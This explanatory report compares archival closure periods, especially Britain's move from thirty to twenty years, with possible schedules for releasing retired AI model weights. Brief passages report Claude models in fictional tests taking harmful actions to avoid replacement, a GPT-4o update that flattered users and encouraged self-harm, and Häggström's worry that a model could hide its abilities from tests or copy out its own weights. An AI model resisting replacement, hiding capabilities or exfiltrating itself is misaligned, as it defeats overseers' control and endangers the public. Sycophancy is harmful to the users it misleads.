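# Closure periods, declassification schedules and the delayed release of archived AI models

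## How archives close and open records, and what an archived model is

A closure period is the time during which an archive keeps an item from the public. Archives close records that are worth keeping permanently but could do harm if made public immediately. The period usually ends according to an opening schedule, a written rule that states when closed items open, on what conditions and who decides. British government files mostly open after 20 years, US census returns after 72, and most classified US records after 25.

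AI companies now face a similar problem with retired models. A company that withdraws a model from service may keep its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. The weights and the code to run them make up the working model. Companies guarded the weights of some retired models because those models were among the most capable in the world when they appeared. Once freely available models catch up, it is fair to ask whether the old weights could be opened on a timetable, as old files are.

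### The life of a record

The British system is a useful example because its stages are clearly marked. A record starts in a government department, which uses it, files it and is responsible for keeping it safe. The National Archives, which holds the records of the UK central government, describes two stages in the selection of paper records. About five years after records are created, when they are no longer in daily use, staff destroy those with no value and set the rest aside. Staff review the remaining records shortly before they turn 20, when the passage of time makes it easier to judge which deserve permanent preservation. Digital records can go through selection sooner, because the formats and systems they depend on may become obsolete before then.

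The record is then checked for sensitive content. The National Archives' *Sensitivity review* allows three outcomes. The record can go to the archive open, it can go closed in full or in part because an exemption applies, or the department can keep it if its security classification is too high. An exemption is a stated ground for keeping a specific item closed after the default period ends. Handing a record to the archive is called transfer and is separate from opening it, so a file can reach the archive at 20 years old and stay closed for decades more.

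Departments need the agreement of the Advisory Council on National Records and Archives to close or retain a record. The council is an independent body of academics, archivists, former officials and MPs, chaired by a senior judge, the Master of the Rolls. A minister gives final approval for retention, usually for no more than ten years, after which the department has to apply again.

The National Archives' *Principles for determining the access status of records on transfer* (2016) also requires a department to give its grounds for closing a record and a finite closure period, on the reasoning that sensitivity declines with time. A department that cannot name an opening date must name a review date instead, usually ten years off. Periods beyond 100 years need special justification, and the archive refuses requests for permanent closure. The closure period runs from the last date in the file,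 even if the incident that made it sensitive happened earlier. Anyone may request a closed record under freedom of information law, which triggers a new review, and the record opens if no exemption still applies.

### Preserving, giving access and publishing

Archives decide separately whether to preserve an item, whether to let people use it and whether to circulate copies. The National Archives' *Records Collection Policy* states that a record can merit permanent preservation even if the public may not see it for many years. Under the International Council on Archives' *Principles of Access to Archives* (2012), the profession's international baseline, archivists work on closed holdings as they do on open ones. They also tell the public that the closed items exist, why they are closed and when they will open or come up for review, unless the description would itself reveal the secret. Archivists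 describe closed items because an undescribed box is easy to forget or destroy.

Access can also differ from one person to another. The same principles allow separate rules for groups such as medical researchers who want statistics from hospital records, provided that everyone within a group gets equal treatment. But publishing a document online gives everyone the same access, and the archive no longer controls the copies.

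For a model, the three decisions are whether to keep the weight file in storage, whether to let people send questions to a copy that the company runs on its own machines, and whether to post the file for download. A company can do each without doing the next, and publishing the file does not guarantee that people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) examines Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta published. Running it at reduced numerical precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or roughly $200,000 before the cost of servers. A historian without such hardware could download the file but not run the model.

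Failure at the first step is the hardest to repair. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a paper on two collections of machine-written English and Czech text, reports that the project did not sample the original GPT-3 of 2020 before it went out of service, and describes the model as "probably lost forever". That is an outside judgment, and OpenAI may still hold a copy. As a result of this experience, the project samples hosted models quickly, while they are still available. It does not routinely sample downloadable models, because it can archive them whole.

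### Four reasons for closure, and how fast each one fades

Most closures protect candid discussion within government, commercial interests, personal privacy or national security. These reasons all weaken with time, but at very different speeds.

Officials argue more freely when they know their arguments will not soon become public. *The public interest test*, guidance from Britain's information regulator, the ICO, recognises that public bodies may need space and time to consider policy fully. That need mostly ends once the policy is settled and the officials who debated it have left office.

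Commercial secrets also become less sensitive as contracts expire and products leave the market, but British law protects them for longer. The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* cut the general closure period from thirty years to twenty while leaving the period for commercial interests at thirty. No explanatory notes accompany the change, but lawmakers evidently did not expect commercial harm to fade as quickly as the harms covered by the general period.

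Records are most commonly closed because they contain personal information about living people. Archivists seldom know when everyone named in a file will have died, so they estimate. The National Archives' *Life expectancy closure period policy* assumes a lifespan of 100 years and treats adults of unknown age as at least 16, which is why many files are closed for 84 years.

Records closed for national security have no natural closure period, because the danger of releasing them depends on circumstances that a calendar predicts poorly. An informant's name is sensitive for as long as the informant can come to harm, a weakness in a cipher machine for as long as somebody uses the machine, and a method of building a weapon for as long as the weapon is hard to build.

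The *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, as amended, puts numbers on some of these judgements:

| What the exemption protects | When it lapses |
|---|---|
| The making of government policy; legally privileged advice; court records | 20 years |
| Commercial interests; relations between the UK's governments | 30 years |
| The award of honours | 60 years |
| Law enforcement | 100 years |
| Communications with the monarch | 20 years, or five years after the monarch's death if that is later |
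| Personal information; national security | No fixed year |

The exemption in the last row, for information from or about the security services, normally applies however strong the public interest in seeing that information. Once the information is in a historical record at the public record office, officials must weigh secrecy against that interest.

### Weights, retirement and open-weight release

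A language model is a program that predicts what text should come next. It converts the input text into numbers and combines them, through a long series of multiplications and additions, with stored numbers called weights. The code is short and fairly standard, and nearly all the differences between models' abilities come from their weights. The weights start as random values, and training gradually adjusts them over an enormous quantity of text to improve the predictions. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. An exact copy of the weights file works as well as the original.

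Retirement means that the company stops offering the model through its service. *Scrapyard AI* (2026), which treats retired models as cheap material for cultural work, describes them as still technically capable and set aside for economic reasons. Retirement comes quickly. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected release and retirement dates for the 50 models that biomedical papers name most often. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, about sixteen months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has scheduled its retirement for December 2026, also after about sixteen months. About 42% of the mentions in their sample were of a model that had been retired by the time the paper appeared or would be retired within two years. They read only abstracts from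 a single field and used a language model to extract the names, so the percentage cannot be generalized to all research. The dates are more reliable because they come mostly from the companies' own notices.

British government departments first sort their paper records about five years after writing them. That schedule would be too slow for an archive of models, because several generations would have been released and replaced before anyone considered which to keep.

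An archived model is one withdrawn from general service whose weights its holder has kept. The holder is usually the company that made the model, so there is no transfer in the archival sense. This affects any release schedule, because private institutions have no legal duty to open their archives unless a specific law imposes one. The International Council on Archives recognises a public right to the archives of public bodies, but it can only encourage private institutions to open theirs.

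The last term is open-weight release, the publication of weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such releases as irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI cases. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing the file.

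The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. This gap, the open-weight lag, makes it plausible to consider a schedule for opening archived models. If the lag held for the abilities that matter, then by the time a model was retired after sixteen months, people could already download others with similar abilities. However, benchmarks are a loose guide to any particular danger.

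Three of the four reasons for closing records also apply to a model's weights. A company has a commercial interest in how its model works, the weights can reproduce personal details from the training text, and a model's ability to help with weapons or computer intrusion is comparable to a security secret. The fourth reason, protecting candid discussion within government, is relevant to the company's memos and emails, which are ordinary records.

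### Why nobody can black out part of a weight file

An archivist who finds an informant's name in a file redacts, or covers, the name and releases the rest. The International Council on Archives expects archivists to do this even when it is laborious, unless the cuts would leave the document misleading or unintelligible. In that case, the item stays closed. Redaction works because the sensitive passage is in a particular place on the page.

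Training spreads a model's knowledge of chemistry across a great many weights that also serve cookery and grammar, so there is no separate passage to redact. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge, once a model has absorbed it, is hard to remove or even to change much. The nearest thing to redaction is unlearning, a further round of training meant to suppress chosen knowledge. But others can train the model too, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026) observe in *DETER* that fine-tuning, a short course of extra training on new examples, can rapidly undo unlearning applied to a finished model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) adds that a low test score straight after unlearning can reflect suppression rather than durable removal. A reviewer who tests an edited weight file and doesn't find the dangerous ability therefore can't be sure that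 it has been removed.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model works better than removing it later. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training text, and several studies that Casper and colleagues review found that this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, though one attempt with gpt-oss did not work. Glarou and Jaggi went beyond filtering and suppressed the unwanted subject throughout training. Bringing their model up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. Their model had one billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, and they used ordinary medical knowledge as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. These methods are applied before a model is finished, whereas an archived model was finished years ago, and retraining it on cleaner text would produce a different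 model.

One line of work could soften the contrast. Some large models contain many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given input. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that can be removed. If this worked on old models, and determined fine-tuning could not restore the knowledge, a keeper could withhold part of a weight file and publish the rest. Until someone shows that it does, a keeper must publish the whole file or nothing. A copy with knowledge removed is a poor compromise in any case, because scholars who want to know how the original model behaved would be studying a different model.

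### What an opening schedule has to settle

A drafter meets eight decisions, roughly in this order:

1. **Default period.** How long does a model stay closed, and from what moment does the count run? For a file it is the date of the last paper. A model offers the end of training, its release or its retirement.
2. **Protection of individuals.** Do personal details in the weights call for a longer period?
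3. **Exemptions.** On what grounds may a particular model stay closed after the default period, who approves that, and when does the approval lapse?
4. **Material with no date.** Does any class of model fall outside the timetable altogether, as Restricted Data does? That is US nuclear weapons and nuclear material information, which is classified by statute and has no automatic opening date.
5. **Partial access.** Who may use the model before its weights are public, and under what supervision?
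6. **Trigger.** Does the model open when a date arrives (a time trigger), when a stated thing happens (an event trigger), or only when both conditions are met? The International Council on Archives accepts either a set period or a condition such as a person's death.
7. **Test before opening.** Who runs the comparison test, which measures whether the archived model would add dangerous ability beyond what downloadable models already give, and what result is good enough?
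8. **Mistakes.** What can the keeper still do if an opening turns out to be wrong, given that nobody can recall the copies?

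## What AI companies have promised about retired weights

A schedule can release a retired model only if its weights have been kept. AI companies decide for themselves whether to keep them, whereas a British government department needs an outside council's agreement to withhold a file. Anyone drafting a schedule therefore has to start with what the companies have said and done.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

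Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the most specific promise. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), the company promises to preserve the weights of "all publicly released models" and of all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with current ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic hopes that better retirement practices will make this less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

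*Model weight preservation*, an essay on the commitment, welcomes the precedent but doubts that storage does much for the last two reasons. It compares weights to DNA. If a laboratory kept a man's DNA and later grew a genetic copy of him, he would still be dead. A model that reasoned the same way about its weights would take no comfort from knowing they were stored. The needs of users and researchers are therefore firmer reasons for keeping old weights, and both groups need some form of access as well as storage.

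Storing a model costs far less than serving it. Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number it offers. The same essay puts the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at under $100 a year. That estimate came from three chatbots and is only rough, but even a cost a hundred times higher would be small for an AI company.

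Anthropic's commitment has large gaps for anyone hoping to open the weights one day. Anthropic did not promise to publish anything, and the commitment excludes experimental models that its staff never used much. It lasts only as long as the company exists, and Anthropic has named nobody to take custody of the weights if it closes. Government files are better protected in this respect, because the archive takes them over and keeps them after the department closes.

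Anthropic will also write a report on each retired model and store it with the weights. The report will include transcripts of interviews in which staff ask the model about its development and use. Because these are ordinary documents, the company could release them on a schedule while keeping the weights closed, but so far it has promised only to preserve them.

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it running. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, every paying subscriber to its chat service can still use the model. Developers can request API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. Anthropic also set up a newsletter for the model's essays, because the model's interview answers included a request for such an outlet.

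Opus 3 has no closure period in the ordinary sense, because the public could use it from the day it retired. But the weights stayed on machines that Anthropic controls, and the company can change the terms or end the service. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for its character and its appeal to users and researchers, and is not committing to treat every model this way.

### xAI's releases and the missed date for Grok 3

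xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone further and published weights. In March 2024 it released Grok-1, a model with 314 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the work.

xAI's next release came with more conditions. In August 2025 Musk announced that Grok 2.5 was open source. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes his post, which called it "our best model last year". The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence allows free use for research and non-commercial projects, while commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines. The licence also forbids using the model to develop or train other large AI models. The engineer Tim Kellogg called it "custom with some anti-competitive terms".

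Such a licence gives a company less control over released weights than it may appear to. xAI could take legal action against a business that broke the terms, but it cannot recall downloaded copies and may never learn who holds them.

In the same post Musk said that xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months, or roughly February 2026, a year after the model's launch. The date passed without a release. About a year after the promise, 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* reported that the model was still available only through proprietary services. 0dev was summarising a Reddit discussion, which is weak evidence, but no news report of a release has surfaced since. Anyone relying on the promise can check xAI's page on Hugging Face, where the company posted Grok 2.5.

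In July 2026, xAI published the source code of Grok Build, a coding tool, to rebuild trust after users discovered that the tool was uploading their files to xAI's servers. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* describes some 844,530 lines of program code. This code is the software around a model and does not include the missing Grok 3 weights.

### OpenAI and the retirement of GPT-4o

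OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after some subscribers objected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The announcement covers dates, user feedback and the new personality settings in later models, but does not mention the weights.

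GPT-4o left service in stages. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the February date for ChatGPT and adds that developers could continue to use the model through the API. But OpenAI had told developers that it would remove one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API on 17 February. A schedule that counts from "retirement" would have to name the service and the version, or the keeper could choose whichever date suited it. OpenAI's developer documentation uses a more exact term, "shutdown", for the point when a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, but a model can reach shutdown whether or not the company keeps the file.

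In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the company preserves the weights of a model like GPT-4o, "even in cold storage", or deletes them. The developer was not asking to keep using the model. OpenAI did not answer the question in either of its notices about GPT-4o.

Other users want the weights themselves. The petition *Save GPT-4o* asks OpenAI to publish them under a non-commercial research licence, and *Preserve GPT-4o as Global AI Heritage* proposes an international fund to maintain the model for education and research. Three days before the retirement, the campaign group #keep4o (2026) demanded restored access and the release of text-only weights. By May it had narrowed its request, asking OpenAI to restore the model for paying users or sell access as an add-on, and complained that the company had not responded (#Keep4o Community, 2026).

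Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly hinted that the company might release old models as "museum artifacts". The phrase comes from 0dev's *Will Frontier AI Labs Ever Release Weights of Deprecated Proprietary Models?*, another summary of a Reddit thread, which adds that no such release has followed. The remark is second-hand and includes no model or date, so a drafter cannot hold OpenAI to it.

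### Whether any company is bound

None of these three companies has a binding schedule for releasing retired weights. Anthropic's commitment covers only storage. Musk's promise came closest because it named a model and an approximate date, but he made it in a social media post with no conditions or penalty, and xAI missed the date without obvious consequences. No outside body has as much say over retired weights as the Advisory Council has over British files.

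General support for open weights is not a promise to release retired models either. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that OpenAI and Google backed a July 2026 letter urging the US government not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. Anthropic did not sign. The letter concerns what the law should allow, so a company can support it and still keep every retired model closed.

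In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, but it built gpt-oss for release. A company risks more by opening a retired commercial model, which it built to keep private.

### The case for eventual release

Researchers have the clearest interest in retired weights. *Request*, another post on OpenAI's forum, asks for the weights of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI shut down in January 2024. This was one of the first large models that a company trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. The method has since become standard, so an early example has historical value. OpenAI listed academic research on models' internals among the benefits of open weights in its comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency.

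Not all of this research requires publishing the weights. A researcher repeating an old experiment, such as one in the biomedical papers that named soon-to-retire models, only needs to send the same questions to the same model, so an arrangement like the one for Opus 3 would be enough. Studying how the model produces its answers requires seeing the numbers inside it. A company could allow that on its own machines, but the researcher would need its permission and would have to trust its claim that the copy was the original.

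The accountability argument is that people should be able to check what a model did. The developer who asked about GPT-4o's weights also asked whether OpenAI documents such a model's behaviour and known faults when retiring it. This matters in practice for GPT-4o because a 2025 update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. If somebody claims that a particular version harmed them, an investigator will want to test that version. The company must have kept it, but need not have published it. Accountability is therefore a strong argument for preserving weights but a weaker one for releasing them, unless the investigator has reason to distrust the company's copy.

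Attachment has produced the most signatures and posts. *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026) reports 1,234 signatures the day after the retirement and cites Grok-1 as a precedent. The #Keep4o group claims more than 1,300 personal testimonies and 645 survey responses. Some users clearly care a great deal, but these figures can't be used to estimate how many, because the participants chose to take part. OpenAI's 0.1% figure is a better measure, though *Save GPT-4o* disputes it, arguing that ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models and that free users could not choose GPT-4o.

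Few of these users could run the weights themselves. Grok 2.5, like Llama 3.1 405B, needs eight graphics processors for a full deployment, according to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*. Publishing the weights would help ordinary users mainly by letting another company host the model for them. A paid legacy service from OpenAI would meet the same need without releasing the weights, which may be why the campaign moved towards asking for such a service.

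In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström argues that users' attachment to GPT-4o is misguided and does not deserve encouragement, because the model's servile manner risks reinforcing their prejudices. He still finds the commercial case for keeping old models understandable and the research case fairly uncontroversial.

### The case against release

A weight file can reveal how a company designs its models, including the number and size of the layers and how they connect. Fortune (2025) reports the analyst Dylan Patel's observation that OpenAI used only publicly known components in gpt-oss, so publishing it gave away no design secrets. Nobody took that precaution with a model meant to stay private. The text-davinci-003 request dismisses the commercial worry because OpenAI has superseded the model several times. That argument is persuasive about lost sales but less so about design,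 because a company may still be using in its current models a technique it first tried in an old one.

Companies also worry about helping competitors, as xAI's ban on training other large models with Grok 2.5 suggests. But a company can also release a model to hurt its competitors. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a model of roughly GPT-3's ability before Stability, a rival company, or anyone else did so. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email disclosed in *Musk v. Altman*, quoted in Willison 2026). This is a reason to fix release dates in advance, because a company free to choose when to open an old model could pick the moment that would most damage a smaller rival.

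OpenAI's public objection to releasing weights has been misuse. It told the same agency that it had offered its early models through an API because nobody can adjust access to an openly released model that turns out to have harmful uses. Altman has also suggested that this objection weakens over time. The Decoder reports him saying in Munich that the lag before open models catch up gives developers time to make the technology safe, and that very good open models would follow "a few years later". This is close to the reasoning behind a closure period, though the length of the lag for dangerous abilities would have to be measured.

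Support cost is the weakest objection to releasing retired weights. The expense Anthropic describes comes from running a model for customers, and if the weights were published, whoever downloaded them would pay to run them. The company would still pay for a safety review, a licence and some working code, but these would mostly be one-time costs.

### Whether to keep a dangerous model at all

Häggström's main objection is to preservation itself. He argues that the tests companies run before releasing a model are unreliable, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do. He notes that users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. He imagines Anthropic discovering, after releasing a model, that it has extreme abilities in biological weapons, computer intrusion or improving itself. The company would have to shut the model down at once, and keeping the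 weights could be "unacceptably reckless", since an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. Because he finds this plausible, he concludes that Anthropic should not have made the commitment.

*Model weight preservation* finds the concern fairly compelling but draws a milder conclusion. It favors a commitment to preserve weights with stated safety exceptions, and suggests that people would find this more credible than an absolute promise. Anthropic's text contains no such exception. As a middle course, a reader replying to Häggström proposed that the company move the weights to an offline, high-security site, let safety researchers study them there for a time, and perhaps set a date for permanent deletion.

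The reader's proposal is the best of the three for most cases, but a review date would work better than a fixed deletion date. The harm from a theft depends on what the thief could get elsewhere, which changes as downloadable models improve. Weights that would be catastrophic to lose this year may give a thief little in ten years, so a fixed date would often destroy them just as they were becoming safe to keep. A deleted model can never be studied or opened, so reviewers should allow deletion only if they find that the danger has not fallen and that they cannot make the storage secure. Häggström's argument remains strong where the danger is so severe that even a small chance of theft is too much. For those cases, the schedule needs to say who may order destruction and require a public record that the model existed and why its keeper destroyed it.

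## Setting a default closure period: the British thirty-year and twenty-year rules

No AI company has said how many years a retired model should stay closed. An opening schedule needs a number, and Britain has set one for government files three times, at fifty years in 1958, thirty in 1967 and twenty in 2010. The papers behind the 2010 change are public, so anyone drafting a schedule for AI models can see how officials chose the figure and how much work the change took.

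### Fifty years, then thirty

Until the 1950s no law required government departments to hand over their papers or let the public read them. The National Archives' *History of the Public Records Acts* traces the present system to a committee under Sir James Grigg, which reported in 1954. The committee proposed that departments transfer records by the time they were 30 years old and that the archive open them at 50. The Public Records Act 1958 gave the public its first general right of access to the records, once they were 50 years old.

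An amending Act of 1967 cut the period from fifty years to thirty, starting on 1 January 1968. A file opened on the first 1 January when all its papers were at least thirty years old, so a file that ended in 1973 opened at the start of 2004. The government sometimes opened records sooner. For example, at the beginning of 1972 it opened most records of the Second World War and the years just after it, though under the thirty-year rule papers from 1945 would have stayed closed until 1976. The archive's history gives no calculation behind either the fifty-year or the thirty-year period.

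When the Freedom of Information Act came fully into force in 2005, it made the thirty-year rule look odd, because anyone could now ask for a paper of any age and receive it unless an exemption applied. *From 30 to 20 years*, an article in the Northern Irish public affairs magazine agendaNi, quotes Gordon Brown, Prime Minister from 2007, as saying it was ironic that people could obtain papers about current decisions on request while the state by default withheld papers about similar decisions made 20 or 25 years earlier.

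### The review's case for fifteen years

In October 2007 Brown appointed three people to review the rule: the Daily Mail editor Paul Dacre, the historian David Cannadine, and Sir Joseph Pilling, a former head of the Northern Ireland Office. According to *An independent review of the '30 year rule'*, the website where the team published its evidence, they consulted from January to April 2008 and reported on 29 January 2009.

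The Dacre review recommended replacing the thirty-year rule with a fifteen-year one. Panopticon's *Proposal to Halve Thirty Year Rule*, a post on a legal blog, quotes the review's verdict that the existing rule was "anachronistic and unsustainable". Press Gazette's *Paul Dacre* reports Dacre's view that the appearance of secrecy in government bred public cynicism and that earlier opening might produce a "more mature democracy".

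Insiders were also publishing their own accounts long before the files opened. Sir Christopher Meyer published his memoirs two years and eight months after leaving the diplomatic service, according to the review team's corrected figure. The Independent reported concern that former ministers and officials were flouting the guidelines on memoirs. When insiders publish this early, a long closure period lets the people with the most at stake choose which parts of the story come out first.

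The Ministry of Justice's *Big reduction in '30 year rule' recommended by independent review team* (2009) says that the new rule was to apply to both existing and future records and be phased in over fifteen years.

Some historians disliked the idea of a shorter closure period. Anthony Seldon, who writes about recent prime ministers, told the review that it "will not lead to better government and could lead to worse." He also thought historians had little to gain, since interviews reveal the outline of recent events long before the files open. But interviews depend on memory and on who agrees to talk, and historians need the files to check them. If the outline is already public, opening the files early also does less damage.

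Seldon's worry about the quality of government was better supported. Officials who expect early publication may write less down, and the review accepted that records can become less detailed and less accurate as pressure for earlier disclosure grows. Historians would then get files sooner but find less in them. Ministers took this risk seriously, although their published reply includes no measure of how often it happens.

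### Why the government chose twenty

When the report appeared, Jack Straw, the Justice Secretary, promised a "substantial reduction" but did not accept a fifteen-year closure period. The Prime Minister announced a twenty-year period on 10 June 2009, according to the explanatory notes to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. The UK Government gave its full reasoning on 25 February 2010 in its *Government Response to the 30-Year Rule Review* (2010). Ministers tabled an amendment to a constitutional bill already before Parliament the same day, the justice minister Lord Bach told the House of Lords (*Lord Lester question on 30 year rule*, 2010).

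The government's main argument was that people still in office should not be distracted by fights over their old decisions. It conceded that few ministerial careers last more than fifteen years. The careers of officials very often do, because civil servants stay when governments change. This is a reason to prefer twenty years to fifteen, but on this argument alone the government should have kept thirty, since someone who joins the civil service at 25 may still be there at 55.

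The government's second argument was that twenty years gave the staff who select records enough distance to judge which events had mattered, while those events were still fresh in public memory. It gave no evidence that fifteen years was too soon. Finally, it considered cost, because a shorter period meant reviewing more files in a hurry.

Ministers quoted the review's statement that neither figure was "beyond argument" and agreed that the choice was a matter of judgement. Scotland, which has its own archive and freedom of information law, reduced its closure period from thirty years to fifteen.

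The government also made exceptions that reflected who had objected to a twenty-year rule. The Northern Ireland Office told the review that its files contained confidences about negotiating positions and community disputes, and that early release could damage a delicate political settlement. Ian Paisley and Martin McGuinness, from opposite sides of that settlement, complained that a twenty-year rule would put "considerable strain" on officials. The government kept the thirty-year period for information whose release would harm relations within the United Kingdom. It also kept it for information whose release would harm commercial interests, because some infrastructure and procurement contracts run for more than twenty years.

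Communications with the monarch and the next two in line to the throne received stronger protection than before. Ministers considered extra protection for Cabinet papers but decided against it. They also declined to open any category of record early, because finding those records would have meant searching ten years of files across government and because historians benefit from seeing related papers together.

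### How the rule has worked since 2010

The 2010 Act changed both the Public Records Act and the Freedom of Information Act. Departments must now transfer the records they have selected by the time those records are 20 years old, and several freedom of information exemptions now lapse at the same age. If Parliament had changed only the Public Records Act, the archive would have received files ten years earlier but kept many of them closed.

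Section 3(4) of the Public Records Act allows a department to retain a record past its twentieth year if the Secretary of State for Culture, Media and Sport (originally the Lord Chancellor) approves. Sir Alex Allan's *Records Review* (2014), which the Prime Minister commissioned, lists seven grounds for retention, including continuing administrative use, the writing of an official history, security, and the lack of an agreement to release an international organisation's papers. Approval normally lasts up to five years, or up to ten for security.

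Another of the seven grounds is that the records are part of a backlog awaiting selection or preparation, so a department can request a delay because it is already behind.

The Advisory Council on National Records and Archives, the independent body that examines these requests, has only an advisory role. Its *22nd Annual Report 2024-25* states that the minister makes the final decision on retained records, and the department on records transferred closed. In practice, the Council's advice on retention carries weight. According to its *Publication scheme*, it leaves any application it does not accept off the document that goes to the minister for signature. The minister followed its advice on retention in 2024–25. A standing authorisation, known informally as the "security blanket", lets departments hold back records connected with the security and intelligence agencies without asking the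 Council about each one.

The Council's workload has grown unevenly:

| Year | Closure applications | Queried | Withdrawn after challenge | Retention applications | Queried | Withdrawn after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 2,038 | 403 | 53 | 734 | 77 | 3 |
| 2022–23 | 3,116 | 832 | 77 | 1,315 | 150 | 15 |
| 2023–24 | 2,794 | 880 | 120 | 670 | 257 | 10 |
| 2024–25 | 4,174 | 974 | 93 | 1,076 | 209 | 23 |

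The Council scrutinises closure applications much more closely than it used to. Allan found that it queried only 69 of more than 3,600 applications, or 2%, in 2013–14. By 2024–25 it was querying 23%. But it holds only four formal meetings a year, an average of about 1,300 applications per meeting. Departments withdrew or amended about 7% of applications after the Council looked at them. That could mean most applications are sound, or that the Council can rarely tell from a short written case which ones are not. When members inspected a selection of the actual files in spring 2024, they were satisfied that departments were applying exemptions carefully.

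### Moving from thirty years to twenty

If the new rule had taken effect immediately, ten extra years of files would have fallen due at once. Departments instead processed two years of files in each calendar year, one more than under the old timetable, so the closure period shortened by one year annually. The length of such a transition is the number of years cut from the closure period, divided by the number of extra years of files that staff process annually. Going from thirty years to twenty at one extra year of files annually takes ten years. At the same rate, moving to a fifteen-year rule takes fifteen years, which is the phasing-in period the review recommended.

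| Year of transfer | Files from | Age of the newer files |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1982 | 30 |
| 2013 | 1983 and 1984 | 29 |
| 2016 | 1989 and 1990 | 26 |
| 2019 | 1995 and 1996 | 23 |
| 2022 | 2001 and 2002 | 20 |
| 2023 | 2003 | 20 |

Files from 1990, the year Margaret Thatcher resigned, were therefore due at the archive in 2016, four years earlier than under the old rule. The exemptions that now lapse after twenty years expired on the same schedule as the transfers, so those covering information from 1990 ended on 31 December 2016.

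In 2012 The National Archives' *'20-year rule' frequently asked questions* estimated that departments would have to review 3.3 million records earlier than planned. Departments usually keep 2% to 5% of what they review, though the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office keep far more. The archive expected an extra 45,000 records a year, which would need ten more kilometres of shelving.

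The cost estimates covered different plans, so they are not directly comparable. According to a January 2009 news report archived on News Sniffer, the fifteen-year plan was likely to cost about £75 million. In February 2010 the government estimated that the twenty-year rule would cost central government about £28 million over the first five years. Two years later The National Archives estimated that the first transition would cost between £34.7 million and £38.5 million, excluding local authorities. On those figures, early review costs roughly £11 a record.

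The review had asked for extra money for the work. The government refused and told departments to pay for it from their existing budgets, because it considered record-keeping part of their ordinary business. Whether a department kept up with the work would depend on how much its managers valued old records.

Local archives started the transition later and received separate funding. They take in records from magistrates' courts, prisons, coroners' courts and NHS bodies, and many are run by councils whose budgets were shrinking. Ministers wanted to know the cost before adding to the archives' work, so the local transition ran from 2015 to 2024. The National Archives distributed £660,000 a year to council-run archives, or £6.6 million in all, in proportion to the records each one took in. It paid a year after the work was done, so funding ended in 2025.

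### Late files and the limits of review

Allan's inquiry followed the mistaken release of two Cabinet Office documents about the Indian army's 1984 operation at the Golden Temple in Amritsar. In January 2014 the press reported that the newly opened documents showed that a member of the SAS, the British special forces regiment, had advised the Indian government. The reviewer had missed the references to this advice, which should have prompted a check with the Ministry of Defence. Other departments had withheld their copies of the same papers. Allan thought it arguable that the basic fact of the advice had not needed to stay secret after thirty years.

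He also learned that the Ministry of Defence had destroyed one of its files on the episode in 2009. Staff had followed an outdated manual, which allowed destruction if two people signed.

The inquiry asked every department whether it was keeping to the timetable. Most said they were, but their returns to The National Archives were less reassuring. The Ministry of Defence counted itself on track by leaving out some 50,000 older files. The culture department held at least 45,000 files whose dates it did not know, so it could not say which were overdue. Several departments feared they would find more forgotten files if they looked.

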